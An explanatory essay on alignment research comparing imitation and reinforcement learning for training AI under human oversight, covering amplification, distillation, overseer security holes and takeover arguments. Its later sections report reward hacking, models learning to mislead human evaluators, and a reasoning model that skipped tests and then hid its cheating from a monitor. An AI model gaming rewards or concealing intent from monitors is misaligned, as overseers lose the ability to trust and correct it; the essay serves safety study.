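William_S suggested choosing a signal for each kind of question, as in his Atari example, rather than using only one of the methods.

| Question | How the model learns to answer |
|---|---|
| What is a good action here? | RL, with the overseer's rating of the action as the reward |
| How good is this action? | Imitation of an overseer who first asks for useful information |
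| What is the most useful information about the action's consequences? | RL, with a rating of the information's usefulness as the reward |
| How good is this action, and why? | RL, with a rating of the explanation as the reward |

Developers could also use both signals for the same question, training the model first on the overseer's demonstrations and then on the overseer's ratings. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, an algorithm for games, already combines the two signals this way.

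RL could teach the system to divide up problems better than the people who supplied the first examples. This would help with tasks like the mathematics questions on which GPT-5.2 needed a person's hints. But it would also move the system further from what people had demonstrated, and Saunders thought developers might need to limit how far it moved. He was most optimistic about the capabilities of mixed systems, though he still found pure imitation useful for thinking about whether such a system would be safe.

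He gave no general rule for choosing between the signals, but the block-stacking example suggests using imitation for questions where the model can come close to the overseer's answer, and RL where it can't but can still produce something the overseer would recognise as good.

### Book summaries trained on both signals

In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained their book summariser on both demonstrations and comparisons. To find out which was more useful, they ran a separate test on short passages from the beginnings of books, using a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

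The same trained labellers supplied all the data. The team trained models by imitation on different numbers of demonstrations. They then trained two of these models further by RL, each on about as many comparisons as it had seen demonstrations.

With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, RL did about as well as imitation with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than imitation with 20,000 demonstrations. Additional demonstrations had begun to help less, while comparisons were still useful.

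Comparisons also took less time. A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 4 minutes to write a summary, or 6.5 minutes for each demonstration. Comparing two summaries took 1.5 minutes after reading. Because labellers usually compared three summaries of the same passage, the average time per comparison was 1.8 minutes, including reading. At these rates, 20,000 demonstrations take about 2,170 hours, while 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons take about 1,380 hours.

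RL models also outperformed imitation models at summarizing whole books, but this result is harder to interpret because the RL models had trained on much more data. Labellers read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The RL models scored significantly higher than the imitation models at 175 billion parameters, but their advantage was smaller at 6 billion. Labellers gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6, but summaries written by people were still much better on average.

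RL worked less well at the upper levels of the task, where the model summarised its own earlier summaries. Training on all levels did no better than training on only the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them. The last large model trained on all levels was worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this and did not rule out a software bug. One possible cause was that the summaries the model had to combine were often confusing, and labellers agreed with each other less when judging the results.

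Some mistakes came from the way the task was divided. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, by which he means a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he wanted to marry her. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, so either imitation or reinforcement learning could have taught the model this mistake.

### Why reinforcement learning can beat likelihood training

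In the passage comparison, RL made better use of the labellers' time than imitation did. This is puzzling because a written summary may contain thousands of bits of information, while a choice between two summaries contains at most one, and the model's own samples add no new information about what people want.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related puzzle by comparing two ways of learning from the same human preferences. The offline method trains the language model directly, making the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The online method first trains a reward model on the preferences. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the ranking.

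They proved that the two methods should give the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of functions and training finds the best solution. Suppose that people prefer summary *A* to summary *B* 80% of the time. Under the standard model of preferences,

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*))) = 0.8

so *r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*) = ln 4. The theorem uses a form of RL that also rewards variety in the answers. Its best solution makes the probability of each answer proportional to exp(*r*), which gives *A* four times the probability of *B*. Offline training fits the same four-to-one ratio directly, without a reward model.

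In practice, the online method performed better when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods used the same preference data, starting model and optimiser. For the online method, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers reduced the amount of preference data. A round of online training also improved models that had finished offline training, without new human judgements.

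The researchers then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, though it should have helped if the extra samples simply made training easier. Online training still helped when all the summaries came from one model, so its advantage did not depend on training the reward model on a wide variety of summaries.

The results best fit the explanation that judging summaries well requires a simpler function than writing them well. A reward model can learn the simpler function from limited data. RL then has to consider only the ways of writing that are best according to a simple reward, instead of every way the model could write. In a maze, for example, a few paths that reach the exit without hitting a wall may be enough to teach a reward model what counts as success, while a model that walks the maze has to learn the best direction at every point.

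If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which shrank the gain to about one percentage point. They then replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary. A judge that can predict this score must in effect know the reference summary, and so could write it out. With this score, online training brought no improvement. They also found that a much smaller reward model was nearly as good at picking the best summary as one the same size as the model writing the summaries.

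These tests are fairly persuasive because the explanation correctly predicted when the advantage would disappear. But they cover only one kind of task, and the researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The explanation supports factored evaluation for the reason Ought gave, that checking is often easier than doing. It also gives a reason to use RL when the model could match its target in principle but the data are too limited to show it exactly how to write. With enough data, imitation and RL should again give the same result.

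### On-policy distillation

Building on earlier research, Thinking Machines recommends on-policy distillation, which combines features of imitation and RL. In ordinary distillation, the student (the model being trained) learns from text written by the teacher. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a position it never saw in training, and its errors can multiply. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token. The student therefore learns from its own mistakes, as in RL, but gets much more detailed feedback than a single score.

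For each token *x*ₜ, the reward is

log *p*_teacher(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) − log *p*_student(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is about −3.9 when the teacher gives it 0.01 and about +0.6 when the teacher gives it 0.9. In one example, the question is how many whole ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and the student treats it as a calculation without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalises the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which follows naturally from what the student has already written.

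Thinking Machines tested on-policy distillation on a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Ordinary distillation on 400,000 questions had brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% with about 77,000 more questions. Thinking Machines estimated that to reach the same score, ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million questions and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on how much of the teacher's computation was counted.

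In a second experiment, the team trained the same base model by RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. Because both models had the same design, the copy could represent the teacher's behaviour. Thinking Machines interprets this to mean that RL uses most of its computation to search for a strategy, which another model can then learn with much less computation.

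Ordinary imitation can cause problems even when the model already matches its target. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model got worse at following instructions. On average, the training data matched the model's behaviour perfectly, but every small batch differed slightly from the average. The researchers suggest that these differences moved the model away from its starting point, after which the data no longer matched its behaviour. On-policy distillation avoids this because the student keeps producing new text for a fixed teacher to grade.

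This method still has the block-stacking problem. Averaged over the student's text, the penalty is KL(student‖teacher), the same direction as KL(robot‖human). Thinking Machines calls this measure "unhackable" because a low value always corresponds to behaviour that the teacher is likely to consider desirable. But the robot reaches the lowest value it can by always failing, because the person sometimes fails. A good teacher makes such cases less common, but the student can still lose reward for a useful method that the teacher would never use.

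The method therefore needs a student that can already produce something like the teacher's work. This is why Thinking Machines began with ordinary distillation, which can teach a student to use words and steps it would otherwise never produce. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training, so a teacher that merely scores higher may not be enough.

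### Copying a strong reasoner or training by reinforcement learning

Several AI companies have compared distillation with RL for models that reason through a problem before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek compares two models with 32 billion parameters. The one trained on outputs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better on every test than the one trained by large-scale RL. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), the distilled model averaged 71.55 and the RL model 58.45. A similar comparison by Mistral found a much smaller difference, 60.71 to 58.91.

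The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes a more controlled comparison, because both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The third column shows how often the model solved a problem at least once in 64 attempts. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
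| After RL | 67.6% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with about a tenth of the computing time, although the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. The Qwen team also emphasises that RL did not raise the score for 64 attempts. This is weak evidence by itself, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and the difference between 90.0% and 93.3% is one problem.

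*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes a stronger version of the same argument. It concludes that RL mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of, while distillation can add new reasoning patterns from a teacher. This fits how RL works, because an answer the model never produces can't earn a reward. But the limit on what RL can teach depends on how much the model explores and how long it trains, so results from a few models in 2025 can't establish that limit for larger ones.

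The pattern has exceptions. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL outperformed a distilled one, although differences in the teacher or the training data may account for this. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments on medical questions, rubric-based RL also scored much higher than imitating expert answers. Their models learned from only 3,500 questions, whereas DeepSeek's student models trained on about 800,000 selected samples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek's samples also came from a reasoning model that wrote out its steps, which gives a student more to copy than a finished medical answer does.

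All the successful students had a strong teacher, and DeepSeek-R1 became a strong reasoner largely through RL on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL. In factored cognition, a group of copies of the current student could also serve as the teacher, provided the group can solve problems that a single copy can't. The copies think in compatible ways, which should make their answers easier to learn from.

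## How a flaw in the overseer reaches the trained model

A student that learns from a group of its own copies can learn the group's mistakes along with its successes. The training signal partly determines how common these mistakes become, which is one of the main arguments for preferring imitation to RL.

In the earlier example of a train journey from Edinburgh to Lyon, one judge confirms that the first train reaches Paris at 13:20, another that a train leaves Paris for Lyon at 13:40, and a third that 20 minutes is long enough to change trains. But trains from London arrive at the Gare du Nord, and this train to Lyon leaves from the Gare de Lyon, several kilometres away. No judge sees both station names, so the itinerary gets full marks and the traveller misses the connection. The itinerary is a security hole, an input on which the overseer behaves badly. In factored evaluation, the overseer's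 inputs include the model's answers, so the model can come across a hole just by answering questions.

In a comment under William_S's post, Wei Dai asked what would happen if RL continued for a long time with an overseer like this. Sooner or later, the model would give an answer that exploits the flaw, scoring higher than other answers without being good. Training would then make the model give that answer more often and so earn the high score more often, until it gave the answer most of the time.

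In imitation, the model copies itineraries that the overseer planned, so if the overseer sometimes overlooks the change of station, the model will make that mistake about as often. There is no feedback loop in which high ratings make the mistake more common. The overseer is also less likely to make the mistake when planning a trip than to miss it in someone else's plan, because anyone who looks up the train to Lyon sees which station it leaves from. Wei Dai thought that building an overseer with no security holes would be very hard compared with building one good enough to imitate.

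The argument holds even if the model isn't trying to fool anyone. For example, the model's reasoning might be entirely about trains, and training might have reinforced it because it happened to lead to high scores. An overseer who searched that reasoning for signs of deception would find none.

### One answer in a million

The two signals can differ greatly. Suppose an overseer gives an ordinary answer to a question 999,999 times in a million and a bad one once. When asked to rate these answers, it gives the ordinary ones 0.5, but it gives the bad one 1 because that answer exploits a security hole.

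A model that imitates this overseer perfectly will give the bad answer once in a million times. Random testing can take millions of trials to find a single catastrophic failure, according to the Alignment Newsletter's summary of a paper on such failures. Here, testers would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer at least once.

Now suppose that a developer samples *n* answers and keeps the one the overseer rates highest. This will be the bad answer if it appears in the sample at all, and the probability of that is

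1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Answers sampled | Chance of keeping the bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% |

RL goes further. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the bad answer, its average score is

0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 0.5 + 0.5*p*

This keeps rising until *p* is 1. The model barely changes at first, because ordinary answers get a reward of almost exactly 0 once the average score is subtracted as a baseline, and the first bad answer takes a million attempts on average. That answer gets a reward of about 0.5. Suppose each such update doubles the odds of the bad answer. The second occurrence then takes about half a million more attempts, the third a quarter of a million, and so on. After 20 doublings and about two million attempts, the model gives the bad answer half the time. Further training makes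 it almost certain, unless developers add a restraint such as a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Real exploits may be much rarer than one in a million. If only one particular 500-word text fooled the overseer, the model would probably never write it. But training can also reach an exploit in stages. Suppose an answer fools the overseer completely only if it has two unusual features, each of which appears once in a million answers. Finding both together by chance would take a trillion attempts. If either feature alone raises the score to 0.6, though, RL can make one common and then the other, which takes about four million attempts at the same rate of doubling.

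*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls this problem reward gaming and describes it as possibly the greatest weakness of its approach. The paper also points to Atari games and simulated robots in which models trained on learned rewards did not game them. Wei Dai suspected that those models had not trained for long enough, with enough computation, to find the exploits. His explanation is plausible, but those early successes alone can't confirm it, since there may have been no exploits to find. Later experiments, in which researchers increased the pressure on a reward and observed the effect, are better evidence.

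One advantage of RL is that it makes the mistakes it reinforces more common, and so easier to notice. A mistake that a model makes half the time is much easier to notice than one it makes once in a million times, as long as someone other than the overseer is looking, such as a user who relied on a wrong answer. The overseer would not notice the mistake, because it gave the high ratings that made the mistake common.

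The flaw may also be in the equipment that records the score. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. People at Magma decide what to reward, but the company's servers generate and store the reward, and their software probably has vulnerabilities that Alex could exploit. A perfectly reliable judge would not protect against this. Training a model to imitate stored demonstrations gives it fewer such opportunities, because the text it copies exists before it answers.

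### Search inside the overseer

A cautious developer might therefore choose imitation and leave the hole unrepaired. Paul Christiano gave two reasons why this might not work.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes using models to predict what people would write. It argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people it copies, so it suggests predicting the writing of people who might exist under other conditions. Those people could be more capable than anyone in the training data, but no more capable than a human could conceivably be.

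Christiano considered a more direct way to get better results, which is to generate many possible actions and choose the highest-rated one. He thought systems would need to do this in ordinary use to be competitive. For example, a system planning a bus network might generate thousands of routes and keep the highest-rated one. If the rating has a security hole, the search can find it no matter how the developers trained the system, so they would have to fix the hole anyway.

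Christiano's other reason was that amplification itself optimises. People look for good answers, and a person with many helpers can look much harder. Suppose the person at the centre of the amplified system asks copies of *M* for 1,000 candidate answers and gives the one that rates highest. In the example above, the person now gives the bad answer 0.1% of the time. *M*, trained only to imitate the person, learns to give the bad answer 0.1% of the time too, a thousand times more often than before.

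The next round is much worse. The person again picks the best of 1,000 candidates, but now each has a 0.1% chance of being bad. The chance that the person gives the bad answer is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This matches the result for a million samples because the person has in effect chosen the best of a million. After a third round, *M* almost always gives the bad answer. The bad answer became common after about two million attempts with RL, but after only two rounds of imitating an overseer who searches.

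Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, described a more extreme version in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. A large group of people of modest ability might together carry out a search that none of them understands, such as a search for whatever wins the members' approval. He expected such a search to find ways of manipulating the members, since people "are not secure systems". In replies published alongside the criticism, Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful search together. He thought amplification would work only if it could add ability without adding that kind of search, and suggested testing the disagreement on simple tasks.

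### Fitting the search to the question

Wei Dai accepted that useful systems have to search but thought it mattered who controls the search. RL searches the same way on every question, and its designers have to choose any safeguards in advance. An overseer knows the particular question and can decide how many candidates to consider, or avoid candidates that might trigger a flaw in the rating.

This can make a large difference at first. Suppose the overseer compares 10 candidates for 99% of questions and 1,000 for the rest. After one round, the bad answer appears about 0.002% of the time, fifty times less often than if the overseer always compared 1,000. But it becomes more common over further rounds, because each round draws its candidates from a model that has learned from the previous one.

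| Round | No search | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 63% | Almost 100% |

If an overseer with an unrepaired security flaw chooses the best of ten answers in each round, and the model learns to imitate its choices, six rounds have the same effect as choosing the best of a million. Limiting the number of candidates therefore only delays the problem. Wei Dai's other suggestion, avoiding candidates that trigger the flaw, could prevent the build-up, but the overseer would need some idea of where its own flaws are. The table also assumes that the flaw is never repaired, but each round of amplification is supposed to produce a better overseer, which might notice the mistake that earlier ones missed. Christiano placed most of his hope in security amplification, a method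 of this kind.

When Wei Dai raised the problem of security holes in a comment on Saunders's post, Saunders agreed that it was real and said it affected imitation and RL alike. This is clearly true of the imitation Saunders had in mind, in which the model copies the highest-rated of many candidates. It is less true when the overseer simply answers the question, as the second column of the table shows. RL doesn't always do worse, either. If a developer stopped RL after 10,000 attempts, there would be only a 1% chance that the model had ever given the bad answer. So knowing whether a model was trained by imitation or RL isn't enough to judge the risk, which depends heavily on how many candidates the overseer rates before someone repairs the hole.

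Wei Dai still has a good argument for imitation where it can do the job, since a faithful imitator searches no more widely than the overseer does. But it loses whatever ability the extra search would have provided. That loss may be small when planning a train journey, but a designer of drugs or computer chips may depend on an unusual candidate that few people would have considered.

### Weaknesses inherited from people

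Imitation passes on some flaws without any search for them. If the people who supply the demonstrations believe a false rumour or give in to flattery, a model that imitates them well will reproduce those flaws.

The rate of one in a million also holds only if questions arrive at random. Someone who wants the model to misbehave can try one wording after another until one works. People are partly protected against this because they differ from each other and remember earlier tricks. But a wording that works on one copy of a model will probably work on every copy that reads it in the same context, and a copy may not remember earlier attempts.

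Amplification adds to this exposure. In the HCH tree described earlier, 19,531 copies of a person work on one question. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a bad answer, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁹⁵³¹ ≈ 1.9%

One bad answer among thousands may do no harm if the person who receives it checks it against others. But it could also spread, like the "universal answer" in the discussion of HCH, which persuades anyone who reads it to pass it on. People can also make mistakes when they divide up the question, and then the final answer may be wrong even if every part is answered correctly.

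According to Yudkowsky, a group can also have flaws that none of its members have. He called Christiano's scheme a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the symbols. The person doesn't know what the symbols mean, so they can't make the answers reflect their own taste in restaurants. Similarly, if kind people each perform one small step of a calculation that none of them understands, their kindness may have no influence on what the calculation is for.

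Christiano replied that he did not assume a group of well-meaning people must behave well. In his view, bad behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hoped to start with weak agents that did no such optimisation and combine them without introducing it. If he is right, imitation could preserve the group's good behaviour from one round to the next. But imitation copies the group's answers, so screening its members for good character would not be enough, and someone would have to examine how the group works.

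### How exact the copy has to be

Yudkowsky found imitation the most interesting part of Christiano's proposal. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but he expected a reinforcement learner that maximises the person's approval to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. A developer can easily test whether the program solves cubes and how many moves it takes, then use the results as a reward. Testing whether the program does anything else is much harder. An AI system might write one that solves every cube while also changing the computer's memory in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. The reward measures *X*, solving the cube, but the developer wants *X* without any hidden *Y*. A model that exactly imitated an honest programmer would add no hidden signals.

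How much of this protection survives in an imperfect copy depends on the kind of imperfection. Yudkowsky considers several:

| How the copy differs from the person | What he expects |
|---|---|
| It behaves exactly like the person but is slightly less intelligent | Fairly good protection |
| Its outputs are close to the person's by a simple numerical measure | Protection disappears quickly if something is looking for small harmful changes |
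| A human examiner can't tell it from the person | No protection against anything the examiner can't detect |

The last of these may be a less strict standard than it sounds, because a human examiner might miss a hidden phone signal just as easily as a human rater would. Developers also can't simply choose which kind of imperfection they get, and a low imitation loss doesn't show whether the remaining differences are harmless mistakes.

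Yudkowsky also argues that imitating a person exactly usually takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, copying the style of Shūsaku, a famous nineteenth-century Go player, well enough to fool a scholar would be harder than beating him. Similarly, a person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky concludes that a system able to imitate people exactly would have to be extremely powerful. Other developers might therefore build dangerous systems first, and the imitating system would itself need to be safe before anyone could rely on its imitations.

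Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve the Rubik's Cube problem, but he did not expect to achieve it or plan to rely on it. He accepted that imperfect copies might be less capable and "mess up all over the place," as long as they kept their good intentions and did not search for harmful goals. To check this, he proposed having a more capable overseer examine how the model reached its answers, and using methods for finding situations in which the model would behave badly. These checks go beyond imitation, so in proposing them he conceded that matching the demonstrations well is not enough by itself.

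### Learning to plan from people who plan

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) suggests how a model that imitates people imperfectly might acquire goals of its own. People often decide what to do by planning, so a model that imitates their decisions well will probably learn to plan too, though not in exactly the same way. If the difference affects what the model plans for, or how far ahead it plans, imitation could produce a capable planner with the wrong goals.

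For example, a person might consider the effects of a decision only over the next month. The model might learn to plan but miss the time limit, because planning without a limit is simpler to describe. The person and the model would agree on most everyday choices. But over a longer period, almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and influence, so the model might pursue both far beyond what the person would want.

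Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was and offered some objections himself. Mistakes in the copy might be harmless, and designers might restrict the kinds of program a model can learn so that it can't plan in this way. And if people's decisions depend on knowledge that isn't in the training data, the model might learn something quite different from their planning.

A commenter on *Imitation learning considered unsafe* noted that Christiano now hoped to imitate only a small part of human behaviour, such as dividing questions into simpler ones, which a model might learn exactly. The commenter acknowledged that the same problem would return in later rounds, when the model would have to imitate the whole amplified system.

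Another commenter argued that a good enough comparison with the human would expose a dangerous imitator. For example, if a person could seize control of an AI laboratory by force but never does, a second model trained to distinguish the imitator from the person would easily detect an imitator that tried. Subtler schemes would be harder to detect, so the second model might need access to the imitator's internal workings. Krueger answered that he didn't expect developers to have such a reliable comparison in time. He was more concerned about the systems they might actually build in the coming decades.

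He also thought that imitation could make developers overconfident. A model that learns by imitation is trained only to predict the next piece of data, so nothing directly rewards it for influencing the world. But if the data come from people who try to influence the world, the model may learn to act as if it were trying too.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most detailed defence of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced model trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training an advanced imitator pushes it to imitate people accurately.

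Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including Krueger's. In their version of his argument, "accomplish *X* optimally" is a simpler idea than "accomplish *X* as a human would", so the model may learn the simpler idea, and the optimal way to accomplish *X* may be to take over the world first. They reply that the model has to fit all its training data, and a model that acted like a human in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would be more complicated than one that acted like a human throughout. Even very thorough human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, is nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper is good.

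In an earlier forum discussion, someone had told Krueger that the data would rule out such a planner almost immediately, since people are never observed behaving that way. Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive. He suggested that neural networks may learn general ideas in sudden steps and fill in the exceptions later. A network might learn to plan before it learns that people plan lazily, over short periods and within limits, and it could be dangerous in between. This possibility seems easier to manage than the original one, because developers don't have to use a half-trained model. But the danger remains if the missing limits only matter in situations that the training data don't cover.

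Cohen and Hutter also answer Yudkowsky's argument that a model able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must contain the ability to reason that way. They accept that the model would have this ability but deny that the ability would act on the world. Suppose part of the model works out how a person might manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account. This produces a plan, but nobody has sent the emails or spent any money. The model also has to simulate human planning, which is good but "a bit lazy", and gains nothing from simulating planning that would use every available resource.

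Another of the six arguments concerns deceptive alignment, the possibility that part of a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue its own goal later. Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how this might happen, but Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples involved RL rather than imitation. They add that the deceptive part would do nothing useful during training, because another part of the model would already be working out what a human would do and the deceptive part would only approve the result. Approving the result takes no ability, so they argue that training would tend to replace the deceptive part with something simpler. They admit that this is less certain in networks that use the same parameters for several jobs.

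Together, their replies make a sudden takeover by a good imitator of ordinary people look unlikely. They are less reassuring about imperfect imitators, which were Krueger's main concern and the kind Christiano planned to train. Because the paper is about extinction, it also doesn't show that an imitator will resist flattery or notice that a traveller has to cross Paris.

Factored cognition raises a further difficulty because the model imitates a person only in the first round. After that, it imitates a group that may contain thousands of copies and may compare thousands of candidates before it answers. If the group never seizes control of anything, much of Cohen and Hutter's argument still applies. But if the group's search has already found an exploit, the model learns to imitate the exploit too, and more accurate imitation will reproduce it more faithfully.

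Cohen and Hutter warn most strongly about RL agents that plan over the long term, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Factored evaluation fits part of this description because it trains for the highest score, but in its simplest form it doesn't reward planning ahead. The itinerary with two Paris stations can still become common under RL without any long-term planning if the overseer keeps giving it full marks.

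## Failures measured under each training signal

In 2018, it was unclear how often such exploits would arise in practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cited its Atari and robot examples as signs that developers could avoid reward gaming, but it also reproduced an Atari result in which reward gaming occurred. Researchers had stopped updating a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

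Training would have looked successful if judged only by the reward model's score. Later studies therefore compare the training score with a better measure that the model never trains on, such as a stronger judge or a known correct answer. Most of these studies call reward gaming "reward hacking".

### Over-optimised reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of new human judgements by using a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. They then raised a language model's proxy score, either by RL or by sampling *n* answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and measured how the gold score changed.

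The gold score rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, the gold score followed these curves:

Best of *n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

RL: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *α* reflects how much the true score gains from optimisation and *β* how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. For the best of *n*, the score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at *d* = *α*/*β*. The divergence depends only on the number of samples:

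KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the gold score peaks when the developer picks the best of about 150 answers. If the developer picks the best of about 24 million, the chosen answer is no better than an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-*n* formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy noticeably more than a smaller one. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

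At equal proxy scores, RL initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-*n* sampling, but it reached a higher gold score before declining. This supports Christiano's argument that a search inside the overseer can do the same kind of damage as RL.

The experiment doesn't show how people's weaknesses affect training, because the gold standard was another model. Each proxy also gave each answer a single score, so the curves might look different if judges answered many small questions instead.

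### Misleading human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimisation could make a model better at fooling real people. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model.

One task was to answer a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer. The researchers tried two reward models for it, one trained on judgements of such arguments and a more general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The other task was programming, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

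The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, and gave them three minutes per answer and ten per program. RL barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgements considerably.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
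| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

After training, the reading model selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that flaws in the experiment may explain much of this. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that the software cut each story to 482 tokens during RL, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward model received the question and the argument but none of the story. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer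 letter for about 98% of questions.

They then repeated the experiment for the general reward, using a model that could read the full story and reason before answering. The reward model received the story too. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the text again in the new setup, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

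Wen's team replied that many companies truncate long inputs, and that the team had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long text. The criticism still makes the paper much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The reply is more convincing for scalable oversight, where the judge often can't see the full text, as in Ought's game about album reviews. However, Ought's experts had read the review, while Wen's model usually received too little of the story to do more than guess and defend its guess.

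### Cheating on programming tests

Developers often reward programming models for passing tests, and a model may find a way to pass without doing the work. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a reasoning model that OpenAI was training by RL. The model learned to end a program before all the tests had run and to make the testing software skip tests. It often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to do this.

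The researchers used GPT-4o to look for this cheating. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the model's actions. They then made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward, so the model lost points if its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After much more training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, and GPT-4o could no longer catch most of the cheating.

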